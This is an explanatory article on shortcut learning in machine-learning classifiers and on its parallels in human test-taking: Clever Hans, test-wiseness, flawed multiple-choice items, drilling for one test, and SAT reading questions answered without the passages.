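# Shortcut learning in machine learning, and its parallels in how people take tests

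## Training, testing and the idea of a shortcut

Shortcut learning happens when a learner picks up a rule that scores well on the usual test without using the ability the test's makers wanted to measure. Machine learning researchers use the term for image classifiers, language models and other systems that do well on a standard test but fail in conditions that look almost the same to a person. Similarly, a student can pass an exam by rote, or by spotting which option looks most like an answer, and still know little about the subject.

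### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cow" or "not a cow". Developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, without specifying what a cow looks like. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections with adjustable numbers called weights. For each batch of examples in turn, the training procedure compares the network's answers with the labels, computes a single number for how wrong the answers were (the loss), and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

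Training produces a decision rule, which maps every possible input to an answer. The rule depends on features, which are properties of the input such as an outline, a patch of green, the number of bright pixels, or the word "not" in a sentence. Developers do not normally choose these features for a neural network. Training settles on whichever features lower the loss, and the loss contains no information about which features define a cow and which merely tend to appear alongside one.

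A perfect score on the training examples proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore split their labelled examples at random before training, train the classifier on one part (the training set) and keep the other (the test set) for scoring. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right. Both sets come from the same source and, because the split is random, contain the same things in roughly the same proportions. This is a same-distribution test, called an "i.i.d. test" in the literature, for "independent and identically distributed". A changed-distribution test, or "o.o.d. test", for "out-of-distribution", uses examples that differ systematically from the training data.

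A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers score and compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and test parts, a measure of success, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which current methods score about 99.87%. They argue that such a score is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right on further items from the same source, provided that the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from that source, and are numerous enough. Concluding that the model can recognise objects requires extra assumptions, and the score is not evidence for them.

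Scores also need to be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy that blind guessing would reach on average. This is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 25% for questions with four options. A rule can score above chance without reading the questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports a chance level of 25.04% on its test questions and a score of 28.09% for a rule that always picks the option most often correct in training. That small gain of about three points required no medical knowledge.

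### Cows, grass and a test that cannot tell

Suppose a developer has 2,000 test photographs, half of cows and half of other animals, drawn from the same source as the training photographs. In this source 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the other animals do not. Consider two rules. The "grass" rule answers "cow" whenever there is grass in the picture. The "shape" rule goes by the outline of the animal, and it is imperfect: animals turn away or stand behind fences, and it gets 90% right whatever the background. (The numbers are invented.)

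| Photographs | Number | "Grass" rule right | "Shape" rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Cows elsewhere | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Other animals elsewhere | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Other animals on grass | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,800 (90%) |

Training reduces errors on photographs like these, so it favours the grass rule even when both features are available. The two rules disagree on 280 photographs, and the grass rule is correct on 190 of them, so a learner that weighs the two against each other will still follow the grass rule.

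Suppose the backgrounds are swapped, so that every animal on grass moves off it and every other animal moves onto it. The grass rule now gets only the 100 photographs it previously misclassified right, out of 2,000, so it scores 5%. The shape rule still scores 90%.

Testing on data from the same distribution cannot reveal this collapse in advance. A fresh sample from the old source has the same mix of backgrounds, so the grass rule should still score about 95% on it, and a test ten times larger would only estimate that figure more precisely. The grass rule would also rank above the shape rule on a benchmark built from this source, and a developer who relied on the ranking would discard the better classifier.

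All of the grass rule's errors fall on the exceptions, though, so someone who already suspected the backgrounds could sort the test photographs by background and notice the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this for photographs of birds that they had pasted onto water or land in the same 95-to-5 proportion. They found 97.3% accuracy overall but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. Picking out the photographs that break the pattern amounts to building a small changed-distribution test, which is possible only if the source contains some. Exceptions also matter in training. On the same kind of bird pictures, Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found that ordinary training reached 93.6% when the training set included a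 few exceptions and 68.4% when it had none.

The cow example illustrates a more general result. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a simple classifier with two features, one whose link to the label is stable but noisy and one whose link varies from source to source. Li measures each link as a correlation, which for two equally common categories is twice the accuracy minus one. In training, this is 0.90 for grass and 0.80 for shape. The classifier switches to the unstable feature exactly when that feature has the larger training correlation. How much error this adds depends on the test. Compared with the stable rule, the extra error is half the difference between the stable feature's correlation and the unstable feature's correlation at test time. With swapped backgrounds, grass has a correlation of −0.90, so the extra error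 is half of 0.80 − (−0.90), or 0.85, which is the gap between 90% and 5% accuracy. If the grass link only weakened, so that the grass rule was right 92% of the time, relying on grass would still be more accurate than relying on shape. Below 90% it would be less accurate than shape, and below 50% it would be worse than random guessing.

Li also works out the case where the stable feature is never wrong. The classifier still gives the unstable feature some weight, but never enough to change an answer. In real neural networks, however, shortcuts can be a problem even when the stable feature isn't noisy.

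### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from moons. Each of the 4,000 training images, half of them stars and half moons, had one shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and moons in the top left or bottom right, so either shape or location was enough to classify every image correctly. The network was fully connected, meaning every unit in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

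Then the experimenters placed the shapes at random anywhere on the canvas, and accuracy fell to 51.0%. A location rule would produce this result, because a randomly placed star lands in "star" territory half the time. (If they had swapped the territories, a pure location rule would have scored close to zero, as grass nearly did with swapped backgrounds.) Both rules were perfect on the training images, so the network must have learned location rather than shape because location was easier to learn. That is not very surprising for a network with a separate weight for each pixel. It can add up the brightness in two quarters of the canvas and compare it with the rest, but to learn "star" it has to handle a star in every position separately.

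A second network in the same experiment, a convolutional one, scored 100% on both the training images and the randomly placed shapes. A convolutional network slides the same small filter, here a five-by-five grid of weights, across the whole image. When the star moves, the filter's responses move with it but otherwise stay the same. This network then averaged each filter's responses over the entire image, which discarded their locations, before classifying the shape as a star or a moon. Geirhos and colleagues therefore write that its design prevents it from taking the location shortcut.

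This is too strong as a general claim about convolutional networks. At the edge of an image, a filter extends past the border, and the usual ways of handling this apply the filter less fully to pixels near the edge than to pixels in the middle. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that networks can recover location from this difference. The task was to say whether a red block lay to the left or the right of a green one, and in training one arrangement appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. A convolutional network with no padding around the image scored 100.0% on images arranged as in training and 0.2% when the two arrangements swapped places. With enough padding for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, the network scored 89.7% on both. So the argument from design holds when a network treats all positions alike. The padded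 network, which could not use location, looks ten points worse on the same-distribution test.

The star-and-moon experiment also does not show that the convolutional network learned shape. The moons were smaller than the stars, and as Geirhos and colleagues point out, a rule that counts white pixels also separates them. Moving a shape does not change its size, so both the pixel-counting rule and the shape rule pass that test. Ruling out pixel counting would require varying the sizes, because a changed-distribution test exposes only the rules that depend on what it changes.

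### Taking part of the input away

Making new photographs or drawings takes work, and the experimenter has to guess what to change. When a task's input has several parts, a partial-input test is easier. The experimenter withholds a part that the task seems to require, such as the passage in a reading test, the question in a multiple-choice exam or the image in a question about an image, and counts how many answers are still correct.

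Experimenters remove part of the input in two ways. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the first, in which they remove the same part from every training and test example, then train a new model from scratch on what is left and test it. This tests the dataset, because if the new model does well, the remaining part must contain patterns that give answers away. These patterns are called artefacts, and they are traces of how people made the dataset or exam. The second way is to take a finished model and hide the part only at test time, which shows how well that particular model does without it.

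Neither success nor failure by a model given partial input is fully conclusive. Feng and colleagues built a dataset of sentence pairs in which each sentence carried a code word, and only the two code words together determined the answer. A model that saw both sentences could score 100% without understanding either, but one that saw a single sentence could not use the code. A partial-input model can therefore fail on a dataset that still contains a shortcut. If it succeeds, the dataset contains a cue, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that this does not show that models with the full input use it. A model that sees only the answer options may also sometimes work out the missing question, which takes skill. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) therefore argues that a high score from the options alone is not enough to show that either the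 model or the test is flawed.

Still, one wants a number for how much survives. Take an exam with four options per question, on which a model scores 80% with everything in view and 45% when the experimenter hides the questions. Dividing 45 by 80 gives 56%, but that credits the model with its lucky guesses, since it would get 25% for knowing nothing. The retained share subtracts chance from both scores first:

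retained share = (reduced score − chance) ÷ (full score − chance)

Here that is (45 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25), or 20 ÷ 55, about 36%. A little over a third of the model's gain over guessing did not require the question.

Correcting for chance can change the conclusion. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula, under the name "chance-corrected blind retention", to a small model answering questions about images with the images removed. The uncorrected ratios are nearly identical on two benchmarks, 83% on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, but the corrected ratios are 27% and 66%. So the model needed the images for most of its above-chance performance on BLINK, but for only about a third of it on MathVerse. The BLINK figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 9% to 45%.

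The formula has no meaning when the full score is at or below chance, and its result is very unstable when the full score is barely above chance. The result is negative if the model does worse than guessing once the information is gone. It also depends on what counts as chance. From the same scores on HallusionBench, a set of questions about images, Ye and colleagues get 79% if they treat the answers as free-form, with a chance level of zero, and −26% if they treat them as yes-or-no, with a chance level of 50%.

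### A working definition

In the cow example, grass is the shortcut feature, the property of the input that the shortcut rule relies on. The intended solution is the rule that the people who set the task hoped the learner would acquire, which here is to recognize cows by their shape. The photographs alone don't determine which solution is intended. A developer who wanted to detect pastures would want the learner to rely on the grass and ignore the animal's shape.

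A rule is a shortcut only if it fails under changes that the intended solution would handle. Recognizing objects by shape, for example, still works when the backgrounds change. Any rule fails on images of pure noise, so that failure doesn't make it a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a wider taxonomy of decision rules, and according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. As a working definition, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change in ways the intended rule would survive.

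## Clever Hans and test-wise students, from 1907

Psychologists who studied animals encountered shortcuts long before anyone trained a neural network. The best-known case is Hans, a horse that the Berlin schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to read, spell, name musical notes and do arithmetic. He gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot, so he tapped seven times when asked to add three and four. In September 1904, a commission that included a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo examined him and found no trick, and they were right that nobody was signalling to him on purpose. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans more closely and published an account of how he did it in 1907.

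### How Pfungst tested the horse

*Clever Hans* reports that Pfungst began with questions whose answers nobody present knew. He showed Hans numbered cards, held so that no person could see the numbers. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Pfungst then compared these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer.

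| Task | Hans right when the questioner knew the answer | Hans right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

This rules out Hans working out the answers himself. It also rules out tiredness or distraction, at least for the sums, because the experimenters repeated each one immediately with the answer known. Tapping has no fixed list of options, so there is no exact chance level to compare with the few successes in the last column. Pfungst attributed these successes to luck, and noted elsewhere that Hans tended to tap three whatever the question.

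Hans was getting the answer from the people around him, but it was not yet clear through which sense. Von Osten believed the horse's hearing was sharp enough to pick up a question spoken only inwardly. But Hans did just as well when Pfungst didn't even think the question, so the signal had to come later, while Hans was tapping.

Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinkers and had the questioner stand either out of sight or in view. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly could not see the questioner and 50 of 56 right when he could. He wore the blinkers in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the failures.

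An earlier test with smaller blinkers had worked less well. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials and in 24% of the 25 trials in which he apparently saw nothing. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen ones, which gives a score of about 53% and would suggest that Hans hardly needed to see anyone. A control that removes a cue only some of the time can produce results that look like evidence for the ability.

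Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped about 0.3 seconds later, by Pfungst's estimate. Other people who got good answers from Hans made the same movements without knowing it. Observers who did not know what to look for never noticed them.

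The movements might have accompanied the answers without causing them, so Pfungst made them deliberately at the wrong times. He asked Hans to add three and four and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results. They are probably the most convincing part of the investigation, because the blinkers showed only that Hans needed to see something, and these tests showed that a particular movement was enough to control him, even when it led him to a wrong answer.

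The head jerk was a shortcut feature, and every public performance was a same-distribution test, because the questioner was in view and nearly always knew the answer. Hans was unusually good at detecting movements that most people missed. Crediting him with arithmetic instead went against Morgan's Canon, the rule in animal psychology that one should not assume a higher mental faculty where a lower one explains the behaviour.

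Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about laboratory rats. The rats seemed to learn their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although a rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. They were telling the paints apart by smell, and their apparent colour vision disappeared once the experimenters controlled for it. The reasoning resembles Pfungst's, but the evidence is much weaker. Geirhos and colleagues give no counts of rats or trials, and their source is Nicholas Rawlins, who told one of them the story in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019.

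### Answering without knowing the subject

An exam also rewards right answers however the student arrived at them. A student may pick up clues from the wording of the questions without knowing the subject, or may memorise the material and know it only in the form the teacher presented it. A class may drill for a particular test, so that its scores rise faster than its command of the subject. These habits have different causes, although people often call them all "gaming the test", and a change that exposes one may not expose the others.

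Researchers have studied the use of clues the longest. Lee Cronbach suggested in 1946 that some people learn a systematic way of taking tests that raises their scores above what their knowledge alone would produce, and Robert Thorndike called this "test-wiseness" in 1951. Jason Millman, Carol Bishop and Robert Ebel gave the standard definition in 1965. Test-wiseness is a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. They added that it is logically independent of knowledge of the subject.

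Their taxonomy has two branches. The first contains skills that would help on almost any test, whoever wrote it:

- using the time well
- avoiding careless errors, such as misreading the instructions
- guessing when a guess can only help
- ruling out options by reasoning

The second contains skills that depend on the particular test or its author, namely working out what the author had in mind and using cues the author left in the questions.

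Only part of test-wiseness is a shortcut in the sense used here. A student who budgets time well can show knowledge that a disorganised student has but fails to show. The claim that test-wiseness is independent of subject knowledge isn't quite right, because one of its reasoning strategies is to eliminate options known to be wrong, which requires knowing something about them.

Cue-using fits the definition best. Here is an invented question about an invented town, so no reader can know the answer:

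> In medieval Ostrel, wardens sealed casks with wax because of an
>
> A. ban on foreign traders.
>
> B. order that everyone always obeyed and nobody ever questioned.
>
> C. epidemic in the harbour district.
>
> D. agreement that let buyers return any cask whose wax seal had broken on the voyage.

The question ends in "an", which does not fit the "ban" in option A, so A is out and a blind guess now has a one-in-three chance. Option B contains "always" and "ever", and absolute statements are usually false because a single exception refutes them. Ruling out B raises the chance to one in two. Two clues then identify D as the answer: it repeats "cask", "wax" and "seal" from the question, and it is by far the longest option. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (Rush, Rankin and White, 2016) explains that length is a clue because question writers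 add detail to the correct answer so that nobody can dispute it.

None of these clues is certain, but a student who follows them through a badly written exam should beat chance. Now suppose the author rewrites the options so that they are equally long, fit the grammar and share no telltale words with the question. A historian of Ostrel would do as well as before, while the cue-user would be back to guessing. (In reading tests, researchers could look for clues of this kind by leaving out the passage, which they began doing in the 1960s.)

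Researchers have long disagreed about where test-wiseness comes from. For many, the 1965 definition came to imply that it is mainly a product of faulty questions, in which case better questions should remove it. Thorndike treated it more as a lasting trait, a familiarity with tests and a shrewdness about the tricks of taking them, so careful question writing would reduce the advantage but not eliminate it. The two views are compatible, since a person needs both a cue to use and the ability to notice it.

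### What flawed questions do to scores

Faults like those in the Ostrel question are common in real exams. Rush and colleagues checked 1,925 questions that 50 teachers at a veterinary college had written for third-year students. Of the multiple-choice questions, 20.6% had the correct answer as the longest option, 15.4% contained grammatical clues and 5.9% used absolute terms. Most of the questions had four or five options, so the correct answer would be the longest about 20% to 25% of the time by chance. Unless the raters marked only conspicuous cases, the 20.6% figure does not show that choosing the longest option would have worked better than guessing.

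Many other common faults make a question harder to understand without giving clues to the answer. Rush and colleagues list negative wording ("which of these is not true?"), irrelevant information, vague terms such as "often", and questions with no clear focus. A student who knows the material may lose marks because of them. In Spain's national exam for entry to medical specialties, such faults seem to be the larger problem. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a review of the papers set from 2009 to 2013, found that the share of questions with faults favouring test-wise candidates fell to about 20%, while the share with faults adding irrelevant difficulty stayed at about 60%.

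Steven Downing measured the overall effect of flawed questions in *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (2005). Three raters who had not seen the results classified the questions on four basic science exams, given to first- and second-year medical students, as standard or flawed. Depending on the exam, 36% to 65% of the questions were flawed. These were 0 to 15 percentage points harder than the standard ones, so on balance the flaws did not raise scores.

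Downing also worked out who would have passed on each kind of question alone. He counted 646 passes on the standard questions and 575 on the flawed ones, 11% fewer. (He gives these as 53% and 47%, but those are probably not pass rates, because they match each count's share of all 1,221 passes.) The median difference in pass rate was 3.5 points, though on one exam it reached 35. Downing considers this construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores caused by something other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

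This design compared flawed questions with different standard questions, so the topics rather than the flaws may have lowered the scores, perhaps because teachers write more clumsily about difficult topics. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, addressed this by writing 100 questions in two versions, one with a flaw from one of ten types and one without. Medical students took a mock exam with either 50 flawed questions followed by 50 sound ones or the reverse.

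Pham and colleagues had predicted whether each type of flaw would raise or lower scores, and only four of the ten predictions held up. Scores rose when the longest option was correct, when a term named after a person gave a clue to the answer, and when the wrong options were implausible. They fell when the main idea of the question appeared only in the options. The other six types had either no significant effect or the opposite of the predicted one. So the experiment supports length as a cue, but a list of cues from a textbook on exam-writing is a poor guide to what changes scores. With 100 pairs spread over ten types, the study could also easily have missed small effects.

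In *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (2026), Moore proposed that researchers keep finding weak effects because they add up flaws that work in opposite directions. A question with one helpful clue and one confusing phrase counts as having two flaws, though they may cancel out. Moore used software to look for 19 flaws in 1,230 questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Chinese platform for third-grade mathematics and an Australian university database course. Before looking at the results, he sorted the flaws into those that give clues, those that confuse and those that change the structure of the task.

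Students took longer on questions with confusing flaws in all three sets, by 14% in medicine, 19% in the database course and 29% in mathematics, though the medical estimate rests on only about 30 such questions. Flaws that give clues had no significant effect on time. Moore had expected students to answer those questions faster, but if anything they took slightly longer. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the two kinds of flaw cancel out, which requires an effect in each direction. One possible reason for finding no speed-up is that the software detects patterns, such as a word shared by the question and the answer, but not whether they helped anyone. Averages over all test-takers also obscure any effect on those who don't already know the answer, who are the only ones a clue can help.

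A smaller experiment did compare stronger and weaker students. Marisol Lopez and colleagues gave a physiology test to 85 medical, dental and master's students at two US universities. Boston University's *New Study Highlights the Importance of Careful Multiple-Choice Question Construction* (2026) reports that questions with more flaws were no harder overall, but the flaws hurt low-scoring students more, especially when the question was unclear. Lopez and colleagues take this to mean that strong students are better at working around flaws. That ability could be test-wiseness, or it could come from knowledge, since someone who understands the physiology can work out what an unclear question was meant to ask.

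Some clues in exam questions raise scores, as in the popular picture of an unprepared student who passes easily by spotting them. But many flaws in questions lower scores, and a flawed exam can penalise both students who know the material and students who struggle with it.

### Learning by rote

Memorising a chapter is different from spotting the longest option. Geirhos and colleagues use two invented students to make the comparison with machine learning. Alice loves history and has spent weeks reading about Hannibal, while Bob learned the whole chapter by rote the night before. The exam asks whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants, and Bob does better. He knows the number, so he would still get this right if the options were reworded or removed, but he would struggle if asked why Hannibal took elephants.

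Educational researchers call Bob's approach surface learning, in which the student aims to reproduce the material. In deep learning, a term unrelated here to neural networks, the student tries to understand the material and relate its parts to each other. These are approaches to a task more than types of person, and the same student may switch between them depending on the assessment.

Scouller (1998), in *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, looked for such switching. She surveyed 206 second-year education students whose course had both an essay assignment and a multiple-choice exam. The students reported more surface learning for the exam and more deep learning for the essay. They tended to do worse in the exam if they used deep strategies for it, and in the essay if they used surface strategies.

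Geirhos and colleagues draw the general lesson that surface learning helps on typical multiple-choice exams. Scouller's result is narrower. It comes from one course, relies on students' own descriptions of how they studied, and is a correlation. Students who found the course difficult might have worked harder to understand it and still done badly.

It is also unclear whether the multiple-choice format is to blame. *The Influence of Assessment on Student Learning* (Scouller, 2000) summarises three of Scouller's studies, which compared coursework essays with a multiple-choice exam, a short-answer exam and an essay exam. Students reported more surface learning for all three exams than for coursework. In the last comparison they wrote an essay either way, so the answer format cannot explain the difference, but exam conditions might. Students who preferred the coursework essay complained most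 often that the essay exam encouraged them to reproduce memorised material, and many also mentioned the lack of time.

The format also doesn't always affect how students say they would study. When 248 Australian psychology and business students described how they would prepare for a hypothetical exam, their answers differed by field of study but not significantly between multiple-choice and essay exams. A hypothetical exam may be too weak a prompt to change anyone's habits. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that multiple-choice exams make students study like Bob.

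### Drilling for one test

When schools face consequences for their test results, teachers have a reason to prepare pupils for the particular test in use. If scores then rise more than pupils' command of the subject, researchers call this score inflation. The obvious check is to give the same pupils a different test of the same subject, one they haven't been prepared for.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this with third-graders in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district had used one commercial test, which they call Test C, until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. Both were ordinary multiple-choice tests. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

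The scores below are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average for pupils seven months into third grade, which is when the district held its tests.

| Year | Test | In use by the district? | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Yes, for the last time | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | Yes, for the first time | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | Yes, for the fourth year | 4.3 |
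| 1990 | C | No | 3.83 |

Published scores dipped when the test changed, partly because Test B had a tougher national comparison group, and then recovered by about six months' worth of learning. Over the same period, performance on the abandoned Test C fell by about four months. Schools scored above average on whichever test they were using. Among pupils who took both tests in 1990, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C, after the two were adjusted to comparable national norms.

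Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils were making less effort on a test that carried no consequences. They gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same type, a few weeks after the real one. In mathematics the median pupil stood at the 78th percentile on both, and in reading and vocabulary the two forms differed by two points. Low motivation or memorising the actual questions would have lowered scores on the parallel form. The results therefore suggest that what the pupils had learned applied to Test B's style and selection of content in general.

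Another possibility is that Test C covered topics that the district had reasonably stopped teaching. Koretz and colleagues therefore wrote another test with the same content as Test B in a different format, including open-ended questions. Such questions may be harder for anyone, so the researchers used results from two other districts to put the scores on the same scale. Pupils still scored lower on the new test than on Test B, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading. Their ability to do the mathematics on Test B evidently depended in part on seeing it in Test B's format.

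The results for reading were less consistent. The median pupil had the same grade equivalent on Tests B and C, and a percentile rank only four points lower on Test C. Reading scores on Test B had also barely risen since 1987, so there was less of a gain to inflate.

Richard Phelps, a critic of this line of research, objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the case for score inflation relies heavily on an unidentified district and unidentified tests. The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot compare the questions or check what the schools were doing. Koretz and colleagues had to promise confidentiality to get access, and one of their main districts still withdrew weeks before testing, citing the political risk. In this paper they also infer the drilling from the pattern of scores, without observing lessons. The gap in mathematics scores between the tests is hard to dismiss, but it is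 uncertain how much of it came from deliberate drilling and how much from teachers gradually fitting their lessons to a familiar test.

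## Reading tests answered without the passage, 1964 to 2001

Koretz and colleagues had to give pupils a second test to find out what they had really learned. Researchers who study reading tests have an easier check, a partial-input test, in which they give people the questions without the passage.

In 1964, Ralph Preston published an early study of whether students could identify the correct answers on reading tests before reading the passages. About ten years later, Jaap Tuinman examined five major reading tests in the same way. Researchers came to call a question "passage-dependent" if people need the passage to answer it. Passage dependence is a matter of degree, and it also depends on who is answering. Most adults, unlike most six-year-olds, can say when the First World War began without reading a passage about it.

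In 1990 researchers applied the method to the SAT, an exam many US colleges use to choose students, and started an argument that lasted about a decade.

### SAT questions with the passages deleted

Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, ran two experiments with 197 college students. They deleted the passages from the reading section, and the students still scored well above chance. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would have got 20%. A *Roanoke Times* editorial, *Guessers May Do OK on SAT Test* (1991), puts the score of Stuart Katz's students at 38%, without saying which experiment this comes from. For a later experiment, which Katz and Gary Lautenschlager published in 1994, FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002) gives 36%. (FairTest is a group critical of the SAT.)

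A student who knew 22.5% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score 38% on average, because a fifth of the remaining 77.5% is 15.5%. The retained share, which is the part of students' gain over guessing that did not require the passage, is also at least 22.5%. It would equal (38 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 22.5%, if similar students scored 100% with the passages, and 36% if they scored 70%. The actual share is probably a good deal higher than the minimum.

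Two other findings cast more doubt on the test, because they showed that removing the passages left students and questions in roughly the usual order. Students with higher verbal SAT scores also did better without the passages. Among the questions on a given passage, those that students found hard without it also tended to be hard for ordinary candidates, who could read it.

Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading section "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension". Their evidence doesn't establish this, because scores with and without the passages can be perfectly correlated even when the passages make a large difference. Suppose three students score 30%, 40% and 50% without the passages, and 70%, 80% and 90% with them. The correlation is 1, yet each student scores 40 percentage points higher with the passages.

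Colleges use the SAT to compare applicants, so only the differences between students matter, and in this example the passages leave those unchanged. But the differences can still be related to reading comprehension. People who read well tend to have large vocabularies and wide general knowledge, partly because they read a lot, and both would help them with or without the passage.

Katz and Lautenschlager later stated their conclusion more narrowly, in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), as the claim that "factors having little to do with passage comprehension" contribute substantially to scores. This claim is about understanding the particular passage rather than reading ability in general, and it is much easier to defend.

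### What counts as reading comprehension

Lawrence Hecht, senior scientist at the College Board, the association that runs the SAT, told the press that reading comprehension is a broad skill that includes getting meaning from the wording of the questions and answers as well as from the passages. The *Roanoke Times* reports that he was not surprised that students could infer some of the answers that way.

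Hecht and Katz disagreed about what the numbers should measure, not necessarily about the numbers themselves. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the terms testing specialists use for this kind of disagreement. A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of the scores. A test is therefore not valid or invalid in itself, because the same scores may support one conclusion about a student and not another.

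In 1995 the psychologist Samuel Messick named two main threats to a test's validity. The first is construct under-representation, which means that the test leaves out part of the construct, the skill or quality it is meant to measure. A driving test that never left the car park would have this problem. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that something outside the construct affects scores. Downing found this in medical exams with flawed questions. Messick used the term construct-irrelevant easiness for cases where the outside factor makes questions easier for some people who lack the skill. Thomas Haladyna and Downing pointed out in 2004 that test-wiseness and cheating are classic sources of such easiness.

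If a college takes a high reading score to mean that an applicant can understand an unfamiliar text, then the 18 points that Katz's students scored above chance are construct-irrelevant easiness, because the students had no text to understand. Some or all of those points may be legitimate if the college instead takes the score to mean that the applicant reasons well with written English. Hecht's definition fits this second interpretation. It is also convenient for the test's owner, because almost any way of getting the right answer counts as comprehension if the definition is broad enough. Defending the test on these grounds therefore requires evidence of how the students chose their answers, since even Hecht's definition would not cover picking the longest option.

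### How students found the answers

Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools sets of reading questions without the passages, then had them fill in a questionnaire about their strategies. The reading questions resembled those planned for a revised SAT, due in 1994. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which made the SAT for the College Board, published the study as *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*.

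The students most often said that they had chosen answers consistent with the other questions, or had reconstructed the main theme of the missing passage from all the questions and answers in the set. Here is an invented pair of questions on which both would work:

> 1. The author calls Verrin's early maps "rumours with borders" to suggest that they were
>
> A. popular. B. unreliable. C. secret. D. expensive. E. beautiful.
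>
> 2. Verrin's later maps differed from the early ones mainly because Verrin had
>
> A. found a patron who paid for better paper. B. hired a more skilful engraver. C. walked the coast in person. D. begun to work for the navy. E. moved to a larger workshop.

A rumour is something heard at second hand, which suggests "unreliable" as the answer to the first question. The second question shows that the later maps were different, and walking the coast is the option that would stop someone relying on hearsay. Neither answer is certain, but together they suggest a passage about a mapmaker who stopped trusting other people's reports. Working this out takes vocabulary and inference rather than the tricks with grammar or length that helped with the question about medieval Ostrel.

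These two strategies were more likely to lead to correct answers than any of the others Powers and Wilson asked about, many of which had less to do with what the test was meant to measure. A journal version, *Answering the New SAT Reading-Comprehension Questions Without the Passages* (Powers and Leung, 1995), reports the same pattern. A reanalysis by Powers found few differences between male and female students, and its title calls answering without the passages a "verbal reasoning task."

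The evidence for this is reasonably good, but it comes from students' own accounts, and people who chose an answer on a hunch may later describe a more respectable method. The students were also verbally able. Weaker students might rely more on cruder clues, and construct-irrelevant easiness would matter most for them.

The choice of students also affects another result. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that Powers and Wilson compared their 350 students, all in the next-to-last year of high school, with 10,000 others who had taken the new test with its passages. The students without passages did worse, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. The comparison understates how much the passages help, because the students without them were a strong group and those with them were presumably more ordinary. This may explain why the largest gap, if 21 points was the largest,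 is surprisingly small for the removal of the whole text. Half of the 350 thought that skipping the passages might be worthwhile if time was short, but most still advised reading them.

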